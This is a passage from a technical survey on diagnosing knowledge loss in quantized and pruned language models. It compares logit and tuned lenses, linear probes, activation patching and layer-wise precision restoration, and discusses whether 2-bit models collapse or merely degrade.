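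A lens fitted on the compressed model helps to separate these explanations. If the answer reappears under this new lens, a change of coordinates is plausible. The fourth reading, which applies the new lens to the original model, provides a check. If the new lens reads "Paris" more strongly in both models, it may just be a better lens, perhaps because its fitting went better. If it reads the compressed model's vectors well and the original model's badly, that supports a difference in coordinates. All four readings should use the same output head where possible, so that changes in the head don't affect the comparison.

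There is some evidence that a lens can still work after its model is changed. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* applied a tuned lens from LLaMA-13B to Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B trained further on conversations. On one set of conversations, the transferred lens did about as well as a lens fitted directly on Vicuna. On general text, its KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher. But Vicuna was fine-tuned at normal precision, and rounding could change a model differently.

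Ni and Zou report a less favourable case. Their measure for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-4-E4B was 0.105 with a lens fitted on the base version and 0.237 with a lens fitted on the instruction-tuned version itself. The two lenses may have used different text, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the change of model. Still, someone with only the first lens could easily have underestimated how much information was present.

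Refitting can also conceal damage, because it corrects for damage that all prompts share even when that damage has made each answer more fragile. Suppose compression shrinks the first two entries of (2.0, 0.5, 0.8) to a quarter of their size, giving (0.5, 0.125, 0.8). The logit lens now gives "Paris" 0.24 and "the" 0.70. If the compressed model's later layers enlarge those entries again, a refitted lens will learn to multiply them by four, and "Paris" will return to 0.80. The curve looks healthy, but the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" in the vector itself has shrunk from 1.5 to 0.375, so an extra error of 0.4 in the "Rome" entry is now enough to reverse their order.

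When a model is badly damaged, a tuned lens can match its final output almost perfectly without detecting the information a researcher cares about. If a 2-bit model answers "the" to everything, the lens's learned map can predict "the" at every layer from its bias $b_\ell$ alone, without using the residual vector. The KL divergence from the final output is then close to zero, but the curve for "Paris" is flat whether or not the earlier vectors contain it.

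One way around this is to train a map from the compressed model's vectors to the full-precision model's output. This can reveal information that the compressed model no longer uses. But because the map is trained on the better model's output, it could itself supply part of what compression removed, which is the same weakness a probe has.

### What linear probes can add

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a chosen property from a model's internal vectors. For a vector $h_\ell$, it computes a score for each possible answer as $W_{\text{probe}} h_\ell + b_{\text{probe}}$. The researcher provides labels and trains the probe's weights to match them. The probe doesn't use the model's unembedding, so it can find information that isn't aligned with any output token.

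This freedom also lets the probe learn answers from its training labels. The vector at the end of "The capital of France is" almost certainly contains some trace of the word "France", because the word is in the prompt. With enough examples, the probe can learn to connect that trace with the label "Paris". It would then score well even if compression had removed the fact from the model.

Testing a probe on subjects left out of its training data makes it harder for the probe to succeed by memorizing. This works for relations in which many subjects share an answer, such as citizenship. A researcher can train the probe on half of the people and test it on the rest. It doesn't work for capitals, because each country has its own answer and the right label would never appear in training. Names can still give clues, so a second probe trained only on the name's initial embeddings is a useful baseline.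 If it predicts citizenship as well as the probe on layer 20, the layer-20 result may reflect the spelling or origin of the names rather than recalled facts.

Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, which replaces the real labels with random ones. The difference between the probe's accuracy on the real and random labels is its selectivity. If a citizenship probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and most of its accuracy may come from its capacity to memorize. A score of 20% on the random labels would make the 90% much more convincing.

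Low probe accuracy doesn't prove that the information is missing either. The information may be in a form that a linear probe can't separate, and a more complex classifier might find it. But a complex classifier can also learn more of the task itself instead of relying on information already in the model. Barez and colleagues therefore advise starting with simple probes and being cautious about any success that requires a complex one.

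The most useful probe for compression is trained on full-precision vectors and then applied unchanged to the compressed model. If it still works on the failure subset, the information is probably present in nearly its original form. If only a probe newly trained on the compressed model works, the compressed model may encode the information differently, but the new probe could also have learned the answers during training. Its test facts should therefore exclude every subject used in training. Neither result shows that the model uses the information, and testing that requires an intervention.

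A fitted lens is more constrained than such a probe because it keeps the model's unembedding and uses one map for the whole vocabulary and all kinds of text. The tuned lens is fitted to the model's predictions and the Jacobian lens is built from its derivatives, so neither is given the correct capitals. A fitted lens is therefore the better first check, and a probe is more useful for a specific disagreement that the lenses leave unresolved.

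### The precision check on DeepSeek V3

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides direct evidence that logit lens readings can survive 4-bit quantization. The paper studies questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", with a row of meaningless dots between the question and the answer. The model has to find 74 and 6 and add them to get 80 without writing out its working.

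They applied the logit lens at every layer and every dot and counted how often the top-ranked number token was the first number, the second number or the sum. In a 4-bit version of DeepSeek V3, the first number appeared most strongly at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. The two numbers were still readable when it answered wrongly, but the sum was not. The lens could evidently decode retrieved facts from these vectors, so the missing sum more likely reflects a failure to add than a general failure of the lens.

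The pattern was similar when the model was in FP8, the 8-bit format that DeepSeek V3 uses natively. All three values remained readable at comparable strength and at the same positions, except that the peak for the second number moved by up to four positions. With a Jacobian lens, all three peaks also appeared at the same layers and positions as with the logit lens, and the two lenses' accuracies differed by less than about two percentage points.

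This is good evidence that moderate quantization doesn't necessarily disturb the coordinates the lens relies on. The simpler lens also did as well as the one that needs more compute. But the baseline was an 8-bit model rather than a 16-bit one, the results are averages over many questions, and restricting the readings to numbers removes most of the vocabulary that could outrank the answer. An ordinary curve for "Paris" is harder to read reliably because it covers a single question and ranks the answer against the full vocabulary.

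The result doesn't validate the lens at 2 bits. The 4-bit DeepSeek model still worked, and Brauer and colleagues had checked that the dots still improved its answers before they examined its internal activations. In the 2-bit Llama models that Zhou and colleagues studied, the main activation directions had almost no overlap with the originals, so a lens made for the original coordinates could fail. The 2-bit models also answered every fact wrongly, so there are no correctly answered facts to use as a positive control.

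Agreement between the logit and Jacobian lenses at 2 bits would not rule out a misreading either. A Jacobian lens fitted on the full-precision model could give a flat curve because it misses information whose coordinates have changed, while one fitted on the 2-bit model could do so because it depends on derivatives through damaged later layers. The settings between 3 and 2 bits proposed earlier would give a better test if the model still gets some facts right there, because we could check whether the lens detects those facts.

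### An order for the checks

The cheaper checks come first, and each one affects how much weight the next can bear.

1. **Confirm the basic calculation.** The lens should reproduce each model's output at the last layer. Correct for any known rotation, and note whether the compressed model trained further.
2. **Measure bias on ordinary text.** Compare the average reading at each layer with the average final output in both models. Treat layers with a large or changed bias as doubtful.
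3. **Look for answers that the compressed model gets right.** Use the robust subset to find the layers where the lens can read known answers. Don't interpret a flat curve outside those layers as loss.
4. **Test the target against competitors.** Include another answer to the same relation and another word connected with the subject. Check the target on unrelated prompts to find its default level.
5. **Apply one full-precision fitted lens to both models.** If the answer is clear through this lens but not through the logit lens, the logit lens has probably misread the layer.
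6. **Refit on the compressed model with the same text and settings.** Compare all four combinations of lens and vectors. Keep the original readings, because the refitted lens may hide damage common to all prompts.
7. **Repeat a fit on a second sample of text.** Use the difference between the two fits as a measure of noise, and ignore compression effects of a similar size.
8. **Use a linear probe if the lenses still disagree.** Test it on new subjects and report its accuracy on random labels.
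9. **Leave the result open if no positive control works.** When the compressed model has no correct answers to calibrate the lens, a flat curve is compatible with both missing and unreadable information, and only an intervention can take the diagnosis further.

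## Testing the diagnosis by restoring activations and weights

If lenses and probes can't show why a curve is flat, the remaining option is to change the model and see whether the answer comes back. A researcher can copy activations from the full-precision model into the compressed one, or return some of the compressed weights to higher precision. Unlike a lens reading, both methods test cause and effect. The result still needs careful interpretation, because it depends on exactly which activations or weights the researcher restored.

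### How activation patching works

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. The conventional version, as *Weight Patching* (2026) describes it, uses one model and two inputs, one of them corrupted. Studying compression requires a cross-model version with one input and two models. The researcher runs the full-precision model on "The capital of France is" and saves its residual vectors, then runs the compressed model on the same prompt, replacing its vector at one layer and one token with the saved one. The compressed model computes everything after that point.

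The effect of a patch at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ is the change in the target token's probability:

$$E(\ell, t) = p_{\text{patched}}(\text{target}) - p_{\text{compressed}}(\text{target})$$

Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.80 in full precision, 0.30 in the compressed model and 0.70 after a patch. The patch's effect is 0.40, or 80% of the 0.50 that compression removed. The percentage is easier to compare across facts because some facts lose more probability than others.

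The position of the patch determines what it can show. If the two models share an output head, patching the last token after the final layer always restores the full-precision answer, because that vector already determines the prediction. Patching "France" after layer 3 is a much harder test, because the compressed model still has to retrieve the capital and move it to "is". If "Paris" comes back, the later layers can still do both steps when their input is good.

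The saved vector is free of every error the compressed model made at that token up to that layer, so a successful patch doesn't identify one faulty layer. It also doesn't prove that the patched vector was the only thing wrong. The compressed model missed many of the lost facts by a small margin, so almost any change might recover some of them. One control is to add a random change of the same size at the same place. Another is to patch in the vector for "Italy", which should produce "Rome" and not "Paris".

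### Patching 4-bit and 2-bit models

Zhou and colleagues patched the residual stream across layers and tokens on the failure subset. In the 4-bit model, patching the last subject token in early layers produced the largest gains. This fits the standard account of factual recall, in which the model collects information about the subject at that token before moving the answer to the last position. So the 4-bit model can evidently complete the later steps for many of the facts it gets wrong.

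Patches at the subject had no effect on the 2-bit model. Zhou and colleagues conclude that its later layers can't pass the information on, even when they receive a correct vector. This result alone doesn't rule out another explanation, because a patch at "France" leaves the vectors at "capital" and "is" damaged.

Another experiment makes that explanation less likely. Zhou and colleagues kept the first layers at 8 or 4 bits and quantized only the later ones to 2 bits, so that the 2-bit layers received good inputs. The cosine similarity between the layer outputs and those of the full-precision model stayed above 0.9 in the early layers, then collapsed at the start of the 2-bit layers. Attention and MLP outputs both collapsed. This is the best evidence in the study that 2-bit GPTQ layers fail even with good inputs.

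The evidence from ablation is weaker. Zhou and colleagues set individual residual vectors to zero and measured how far the correct answer's probability fell. The 4-bit model depended on the same subject token and layers as the full-precision model, though the effects were smaller. The 2-bit model showed only a diffuse pattern, which they interpret as a breakdown of processing. But its probability for the correct answer was already near zero, so no ablation could lower it much, and we would expect a diffuse pattern whether or not the model still had critical positions. The same problem applies, to a lesser extent, to the smaller effects at 4 bits.

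### Quantizing the model from the first layer up

Zhou and colleagues also built hybrid models by starting with full precision and quantizing more layers from the bottom up. The table shows how many facts Llama-3.1-8B still got right when the lowest layers had 2 bits and the rest had 16.

| Layers at 2 bits | Robust subset | Failure subset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| First | 65.47% | 15.03% |
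| First two | 41.65% | 5.29% |
| First three | 24.66% | 2.50% |
| First four | 10.72% | 1.04% |
| First six | 2.51% | 0.38% |

Two damaged layers were enough to lose most of the robust facts, although the other 30 layers were intact. Zhou and colleagues describe the damage as instantaneous and irreversible. It was irreversible in the sense that later full-precision layers did not undo the error. "Instantaneous" is harder to accept, because the damage seems to build up across layers, though steeply. Almost two thirds of the robust facts survived a 2-bit first layer, and the next three layers removed 36%, 41% and 57% of the remaining facts in turn.

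The facts in the failure subset were fragile at 4 bits, and they were also much more fragile with a single 2-bit layer. This is further evidence that 2-bit and 4-bit damage have something in common, since otherwise there would be little reason for the same facts to fail first.

At 4 bits, the location of the damage depended on the model. Accuracy on the failure subset dropped sharply in Llama and Mistral once the first few layers were quantized, but declined smoothly across all layers in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The same difference appeared when layers were quantized one at a time.

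Zhou and colleagues then quantized one kind of weight matrix throughout the model. In attention, the query and key matrices determine which tokens a position reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them. In an MLP, the gate and up matrices set the activity of the neurons, and the down matrix turns that activity into an update to the residual stream. These are Llama's scores on the failure subset:

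| Part quantized in every layer | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP matrices | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| MLP gate and up | 70.7% | 4.8% |
| MLP down | 49.6% | 4.2% |
| All attention matrices | 53.9% | 9.4% |
| Attention query and key | 89.7% | 48.9% |
| Attention value | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Attention output | 88.6% | 41.5% |

At both precisions, rounding the query and key matrices, which determine where the model attends, did less harm than rounding the weights that carry content. With 2-bit query and key matrices, the model still recalled 49% of the facts, about as many as with a 4-bit down matrix, although Zhou and colleagues write that no module remains robust at 2 bits. The facts tested were also those most likely to fail. So 2-bit rounding disables some components more than others, and the total collapse comes from rounding all of them together.

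### Why the curves can separate far from the source

Repairing the weights from the layer where the compressed and full-precision answer curves separate can leave most of the damage in place. Chang and colleagues tried this on Mistral-Nemo-12B, whose 3-bit loss curve visibly diverged from the full-precision one at layer 33. They returned the weights of the last seven layers to 16 bits. On the passages with the largest quantization errors, this lowered perplexity from 8.67 to 8.05, closing about a fifth of the gap to the full-precision value of 5.60.

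They had much more success with activations. They patched one kind of activation at a time throughout the upper half of each 3-bit AWQ model, again on the passages with the largest errors.

| Activations from the full-precision model | Perplexity, Mistral-12B | Perplexity, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.67 | 10.68 |
| Attention outputs | 7.61 | 9.27 |
| MLP up outputs | 12.49 | 9.97 |
| MLP gate outputs | 6.13 | 6.42 |
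| Complete MLP outputs | 6.05 | 5.95 |
| Full-precision model | 5.60 | 5.62 |

Patching the gate outputs closed 83% of the gap in Mistral, almost as much as replacing the complete MLP outputs. This is plausible because the gates control how much each neuron contributes. But the gate weights aren't necessarily the source of the error. In a Llama-3-8B model with 3-bit NormalFloat weights, most of the error came from the vectors that reached the gates. Giving the gates clean inputs lowered perplexity from 11.02 to 6.53, while returning the gate weights to 16 bits lowered it only to 10.45.

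These patches give the compressed model a lot of help, because each clean gate output in the upper half depends on all the lower layers of the full-precision model. Patching many upper layers at once is close to having the full-precision model answer instead. Patching shows which activations are sufficient to restore performance, but the weights that first introduced the error may be in much lower layers.

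A patch that makes the model worse can also mislead, because compression may still have damaged the component it restores. In Mistral, replacing the up outputs with more accurate ones raised perplexity from 8.67 to 12.49. An MLP multiplies each gate output by the matching up output, so errors in the two can partly cancel. For example, if compression changes the correct values 2 and 3 to 3 and 2, the product is still 6, but restoring only the second value gives 3 × 3 = 9. It is unclear whether this happened in Mistral.

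Patching can also pick out places where a model does its normal work, which researchers may mistake for places where compression did special harm. Sathyanarayanan and Xu patched attention heads in models with 4-bit activations, using a task that required finding a value earlier in the prompt. The damage passed through a few dozen heads rather than any single head or path. Random noise of matching size passed through the same heads, which suggests that they are important for retrieval and that almost any disturbance would show up there. The hotspot at the subject token in Zhou and colleagues' 4-bit model may have a similar explanation, and the same noise control would test it.

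Knowing the route did not lead to a repair in that study either. Sathyanarayanan and Xu set criteria for success in advance, and all five of their attempts to repair or explain the damage failed, including steering the heads and keeping them at 8 bits.

### Returning precision to individual layers

Restoring weights is a more practical test than patching because a user can deploy the result. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, tested nine models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 22 tasks, including factual questions, reading comprehension and symbolic puzzles. They rounded each model to 4 bits using round-to-nearest with one scale per weight-matrix row. Then they raised one layer at a time to 8 bits and measured how much of the gap between the 4-bit and 8-bit scores each change closed.

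The damage was mostly spread across many layers. Hu and Ramachandran ranked the layers by how much of the gap each one recovered when restored alone, then restored them in that order. On average, they had to restore 20% of the layers to recover half of the gap, 49% to recover three quarters and 73% to recover nine tenths. These figures are optimistic because the ranking and the scoring used the same test questions.

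None of the low-compute methods tested could reliably predict which layers to restore. Activation patching, used to find the layers that predictions depend on most, identified the first and last layers, but restoring that pair recovered at most 13% of the gap in six of the nine models. Rounding error in the weights was also a poor predictor. In Qwen3-8B, the three layers most useful to restore accounted for only about 7% of the total rounding error. Changes in the activity of attention heads correlated with lost accuracy (0.38), but the correlation dropped to 0.05 after adjusting for the model and the type of task.

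They then compared two ways to use an extra 0.146 bits per weight. One is to use a separate scale for every 128 weights in all layers, and the other is to raise the most useful layers to 8 bits. In most of these models, the extra bits are enough to raise only one or two layers. The table shows the share of the gap that each option closed. It omits one of the nine models because that model's dimensions don't divide into groups of 128.

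| Model | Finer scales everywhere | Best layers at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 78.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.6% | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.9% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66.9% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64.9% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.9% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.1% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 33.4% | 4.8% |

Finer scales did better in every model, by 21 to 52 percentage points, so they are the sensible first step for keeping facts in a deployed model. Protecting a few layers may still help afterwards. Zhou and colleagues' models already used groups of 128, so they lost facts despite having finer scales. Hu and Ramachandran did not test whether the damage that remains after using finer scales is equally spread out.

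Local protection may also be better suited to narrow tasks. A small informal experiment tested it on word-labelling tasks, such as finding names in text. It used linear probes on every layer to identify those that built up the relevant labels, then kept those layers at 8 bits and reduced the rest to 2. The resulting BERT model averaged 5 bits and kept nearly all its accuracy, while a version with 5 bits in every layer lost most of its accuracy. The uniform version is an oddly weak baseline, since models normally lose little accuracy at 5 bits. General knowledge is also less likely than grammatical labels to depend on a handful of layers.

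### Conflicting results for Qwen and Mistral

Qwen3-8B was the main exception in Hu and Ramachandran's study. Restoring layer 4 (counting from zero) closed 40% of the gap. Also restoring layer 2 brought this to 88%, and restoring layer 6 as well closed the rest. However, Zhou and colleagues found that the same model degraded smoothly, with no particularly sensitive layers.

The conflict probably comes partly from the direction of the test. Zhou and colleagues started with a clean model and added damaged layers, while Hu and Ramachandran mainly started with a damaged model and repaired layers. Hu and Ramachandran also quantized single layers of a clean Qwen3-8B, and each caused at most 13% of the total damage. The damage in Qwen3-8B therefore looks fairly evenly spread across layers in this test but highly concentrated in the repair test.

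This can happen when errors interact. No single layer recovered more than 40 points by itself, but restoring layer 2 added 48 points once layer 4 was already restored. A clean model may tolerate an error in either layer but fail when both are damaged. In that case, no single answer about which layer causes the damage holds for both tests.

The quantizer is another likely reason. Qwen3-8B's average score fell from 0.411 at full precision to 0.171 with one scale per row. It was 0.359 with a scale for every 128 weights, and 0.470 when GPTQ was added, though Hu and Ramachandran treat that last score as an outlier because it is above full precision. Most of the damage that Hu and Ramachandran located disappeared under finer scales. A few very large weights in layers 2, 4 and 6 could explain this, since one such weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole row. Zhou and colleagues used GPTQ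 with the finer scales, so they may have been studying the more evenly spread damage that remained.

The studies also disagree about Mistral-7B, though this disagreement gets less attention because both call the damage localized. Zhou and colleagues found the damage in the first few layers, but in the other study, restoring the last layer helped most, closing 51% of the gap. The choice of tasks may explain some of the difference. Recalling a fact depends on early processing of the subject, but the 22 tasks also included matching brackets and answering questions about a passage. The studies agreed only on Llama, which was most sensitive in the first few layers.

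To settle these conflicts, a study would need to use one quantizer and one set of facts, and run the test in both directions. Until then, a map of sensitive layers applies only to the quantizer and tasks used to make it.

### Repairing 4-bit failures

Zhou and colleagues used their maps to design a two-stage repair. The first stage protects weights. In Llama and Mistral, it keeps the first two layers at 8 bits, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. In Qwen and Gemma, it protects weights with high kurtosis, a measure of how extreme a distribution's outliers are, for an average of 4.1 bits.

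The second stage amplifies an intermediate prediction. After protection, the logit lens still showed support for correct answers declining in the last layers, so Zhou and colleagues picked the layer with the lowest entropy and multiplied its logits by a factor $\alpha$. The table gives the share of the failure subset that each version got right. The last column, calculated from the sizes of the two subsets, gives the share of robust answers that the full repair could break before it stopped producing a net gain.

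| Model | Protection only | With amplification | $\alpha$ | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.91% | 75.19% | 3 | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.86% | 81.26% | 9 | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.24% | 79.88% | 7 | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.85% | 64.08% | 2 | 9% |

The protection result for Llama is convincing. Protection recovered 68% of these facts, whereas switching to 4-bit AWQ recovered 28%, so the improvement is well above what we would expect from a different set of rounding errors. The result also fits the patching experiment, in which the early layers appeared to be the source of the damage. The other three models have no AWQ baseline. For all four models, protecting an equal number of randomly chosen weights would be a better comparison.

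Amplification is harder to judge because Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they chose $\alpha$, which ranges from 2 to 9 with no obvious pattern. If they picked the value that worked best on the failure subset, the reported scores overestimate performance on new facts. This matters most for Qwen, where amplification accounts for half of the recovery.

They also report no results for the repaired models on the robust subset, where amplification could easily reduce accuracy. Multiplying all of a layer's logits by $\alpha$ leaves their order unchanged, so the repair can change an answer only by giving that layer more weight relative to later ones. Suppose "Paris" leads "Lyon" by 4 to 3 at the chosen layer, and later layers add 0.5 to "Paris" and 2 to "Lyon", so the model answers "Lyon" by 5 to 4.5. With $\alpha = 3$ and the same later additions, "Paris" wins by 12.5 to 11.

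Suppose instead that "Lyon" leads at the chosen layer and later layers correctly raise "Paris" above it. The same amplification then turns a right answer into a wrong one. This is a real risk because late layers do correct some answers in uncompressed models. In Gemma, the repair would cause a net loss if it broke more than 9% of the robust answers.

The two stages also support different conclusions about whether knowledge was lost. Amplification adds no information about France, so if it restores "Paris" with settings chosen on other facts, the answer must have been present in the compressed model. Protection replaces 4-bit weights with more precise ones, so it may restore details that the 4-bit model no longer had. If only protection recovers a fact, that fact was vulnerable to rounding in those weights, but we can't conclude that the 4-bit model still stored it.

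*ResCom* (2026), a newer repair, also restores information that compression had removed. It adds a small correction to a quantized model, based on the rounding residual, the part of each activation that quantization discards. It does this without changing the model's existing weights or training it further. The correction raised Llama-3-8B's score on the math test GSM8K from 23.96% to 36.16%, and its MMLU score by 2.89 points.

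### Forgotten or displaced knowledge

An older approach compared retraining with prompting. Hoang and colleagues found that trained prompts helped a 3-bit Llama-7B more than LoRA, which trains small additional weight matrices, so they judged the lost knowledge to be "displaced" rather than "forgotten". Their results for a version of the same model with half its weights pruned fit that view less well.

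| Llama-7B on TriviaQA | Compressed | Best with LoRA | Best with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-bit GPTQ | 33.0% | 34.9% | 36.4% |
| Half the weights removed | 28.9% | 33.3% | 30.9% |

By the study's reasoning, the second row suggests that pruning made the model forget. This is plausible, since pruning deletes weights and quantization only rounds them. But the pattern may not be general, because in OPT-6.7B the two methods' best results on the same test differed by less than half a point under both pruning and quantization.

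The test also can't separate the explanations as cleanly as the terms suggest. LoRA can redirect a model to facts it still stores, just as a prompt can. A trained prompt can also help the model with the question format, a benefit unrelated to compression. Hoang and colleagues do not report how much the same prompts help the uncompressed model. If the prompts also raised its score by three points, a three-point gain in the compressed model would not be evidence of recovered knowledge.

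*Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) pruned half of Gemma-4-12B and then used self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs. This raised accuracy by 6.31 points on science questions and 9.27 points on tool use. Because the method involves further training, we can't tell from these gains how much of the recovered ability was still in the pruned weights.

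A better test would keep the facts used for repair separate from those used for evaluation. A researcher could train the compressed model on the capitals of half the countries and test it on the others, after checking that the training text doesn't mention them. If "Madrid" returns without any training on Spain, the fact must have survived in some form. If only the trained capitals return, the model may have relearned them. Giving the full-precision model the same training would measure any improvement unrelated to compression.

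### Whether two bits are too few

Zhou and colleagues tried their protection methods on the 2-bit models, along with EoRA, which adds a small correction to each layer, but none of them worked. They conclude that fixing computation collapse requires rebuilding the model's components, for example by fine-tuning. This may be true of a model that GPTQ has already reduced to 2 bits, but these failures don't show that 2-bit weights can't hold the knowledge.

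The choice of rounding levels already makes a large difference. In the round-to-nearest example at the start, rounding to 2 bits turned the weights 0.70, −0.42, 0.18 and −0.06 into 0.70, −0.70, 0 and 0. That grid has a level at zero and effectively uses only three of its four levels. *ParetoQ* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recommends a balanced grid without a zero for 2-bit models. For these weights, its levels would be ±0.175 and ±0.525, and the weights would round to 0.525, −0.525, 0.175 and −0.175. The sum of the squared errors falls from 0.114 to 0.055 with the same number of bits.

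More elaborate methods round several weights together. *E8-QAT* (Lei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) maps each group of eight weights to one of 65,536 points in an eight-dimensional lattice. Storing the choice takes 16 bits, or 2 per weight. Eight separate 2-bit weights also have 65,536 possible combinations, but the lattice arranges its points more efficiently. The method first mixes the weights with a rotation so that no single outlier dominates.

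They tested 2-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in Zhou and colleagues' study, on four multiple-choice tests of reasoning and common sense. Random guessing would score about 37.5% on average, so the last column shows how much of the full-precision model's margin over guessing each version kept.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Average accuracy | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 72.54% | 100% |
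| 2-bit round-to-nearest | 38.87% | 4% |
| 2-bit GPTQ | 37.95% | 1% |
| 2-bit UniSVQ, no further training | 60.54% | 66% |
| 2-bit lattice, no further training | 63.44% | 74% |
| 2-bit lattice, further training | 65.11% | 79% |

GPTQ left the model at chance, which agrees with the collapse that Zhou and colleagues saw. The lattice version kept about three quarters of the margin at nominally the same precision, even before further training, which added little. UniSVQ did almost as well even though it rounds each weight separately, so the lattice itself explains only a small part of the improvement. The model's total collapse at 2 bits is therefore largely due to the quantization method.

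*D²Quant* (2026), which also quantizes models to 2 bits without retraining them, supports this conclusion. It achieved lower perplexity than GPTQ on Llama and Qwen models of every size tested. It also improved accuracy in nearly all of them on MMLU, which is somewhat closer to a test of factual knowledge than perplexity is.

These methods go back to the full-precision weights and compress them differently, rather than repairing a collapsed model. They show that a working 2-bit model is possible. This is consistent with the failed repairs, which tested what can be recovered after a model has collapsed.

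Multiple-choice scores may also make the 2-bit models look better than they are. Lei and colleagues quantized only the expert MLPs of a larger Qwen model, which hold about 92% of its weights. With 2-bit GPTQ, the model's multiple-choice average fell only from 73.93% to 70.48%, but its score on writing code fell from 81.42% to 20.38%. Open-ended questions about facts could likewise reveal losses that the four tests miss.

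Experiments with training for low precision give some support to a threshold between 3 and 2 bits. Liu and colleagues trained quantized models and measured how far their weights moved from the full-precision starting point. At 3 and 4 bits, the weights changed by 10–20%, and accuracy returned almost to normal after about 10 billion tokens. At 2 bits and below, the weights changed by about 40%, and accuracy levelled off after about 30 billion tokens without fully recovering. The researchers call the first pattern compensation and the second reconstruction, which resembles the distinction between degradation and collapse.

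But 30 billion tokens of text contain many facts, so a 2-bit model trained on them may have relearned some of its answers. The untrained lattice version of Llama is more useful here because its weights come from the original model by rounding alone. Its method also undoes the rotation within each layer, so the residual stream keeps its original coordinates, and the logit lens and activation patching can be applied directly.

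The obvious next experiment is to run that model on Zhou and colleagues' prompts. It should get some facts right, and those would serve as the positive controls that their 2-bit GPTQ models lacked. If its lost answers form weakly and return after patching at the subject, that would be signal degradation at 2 bits. If they never form and patching has no effect, even though other facts survive in the same model, the case for collapse as a separate kind of failure would be much stronger.
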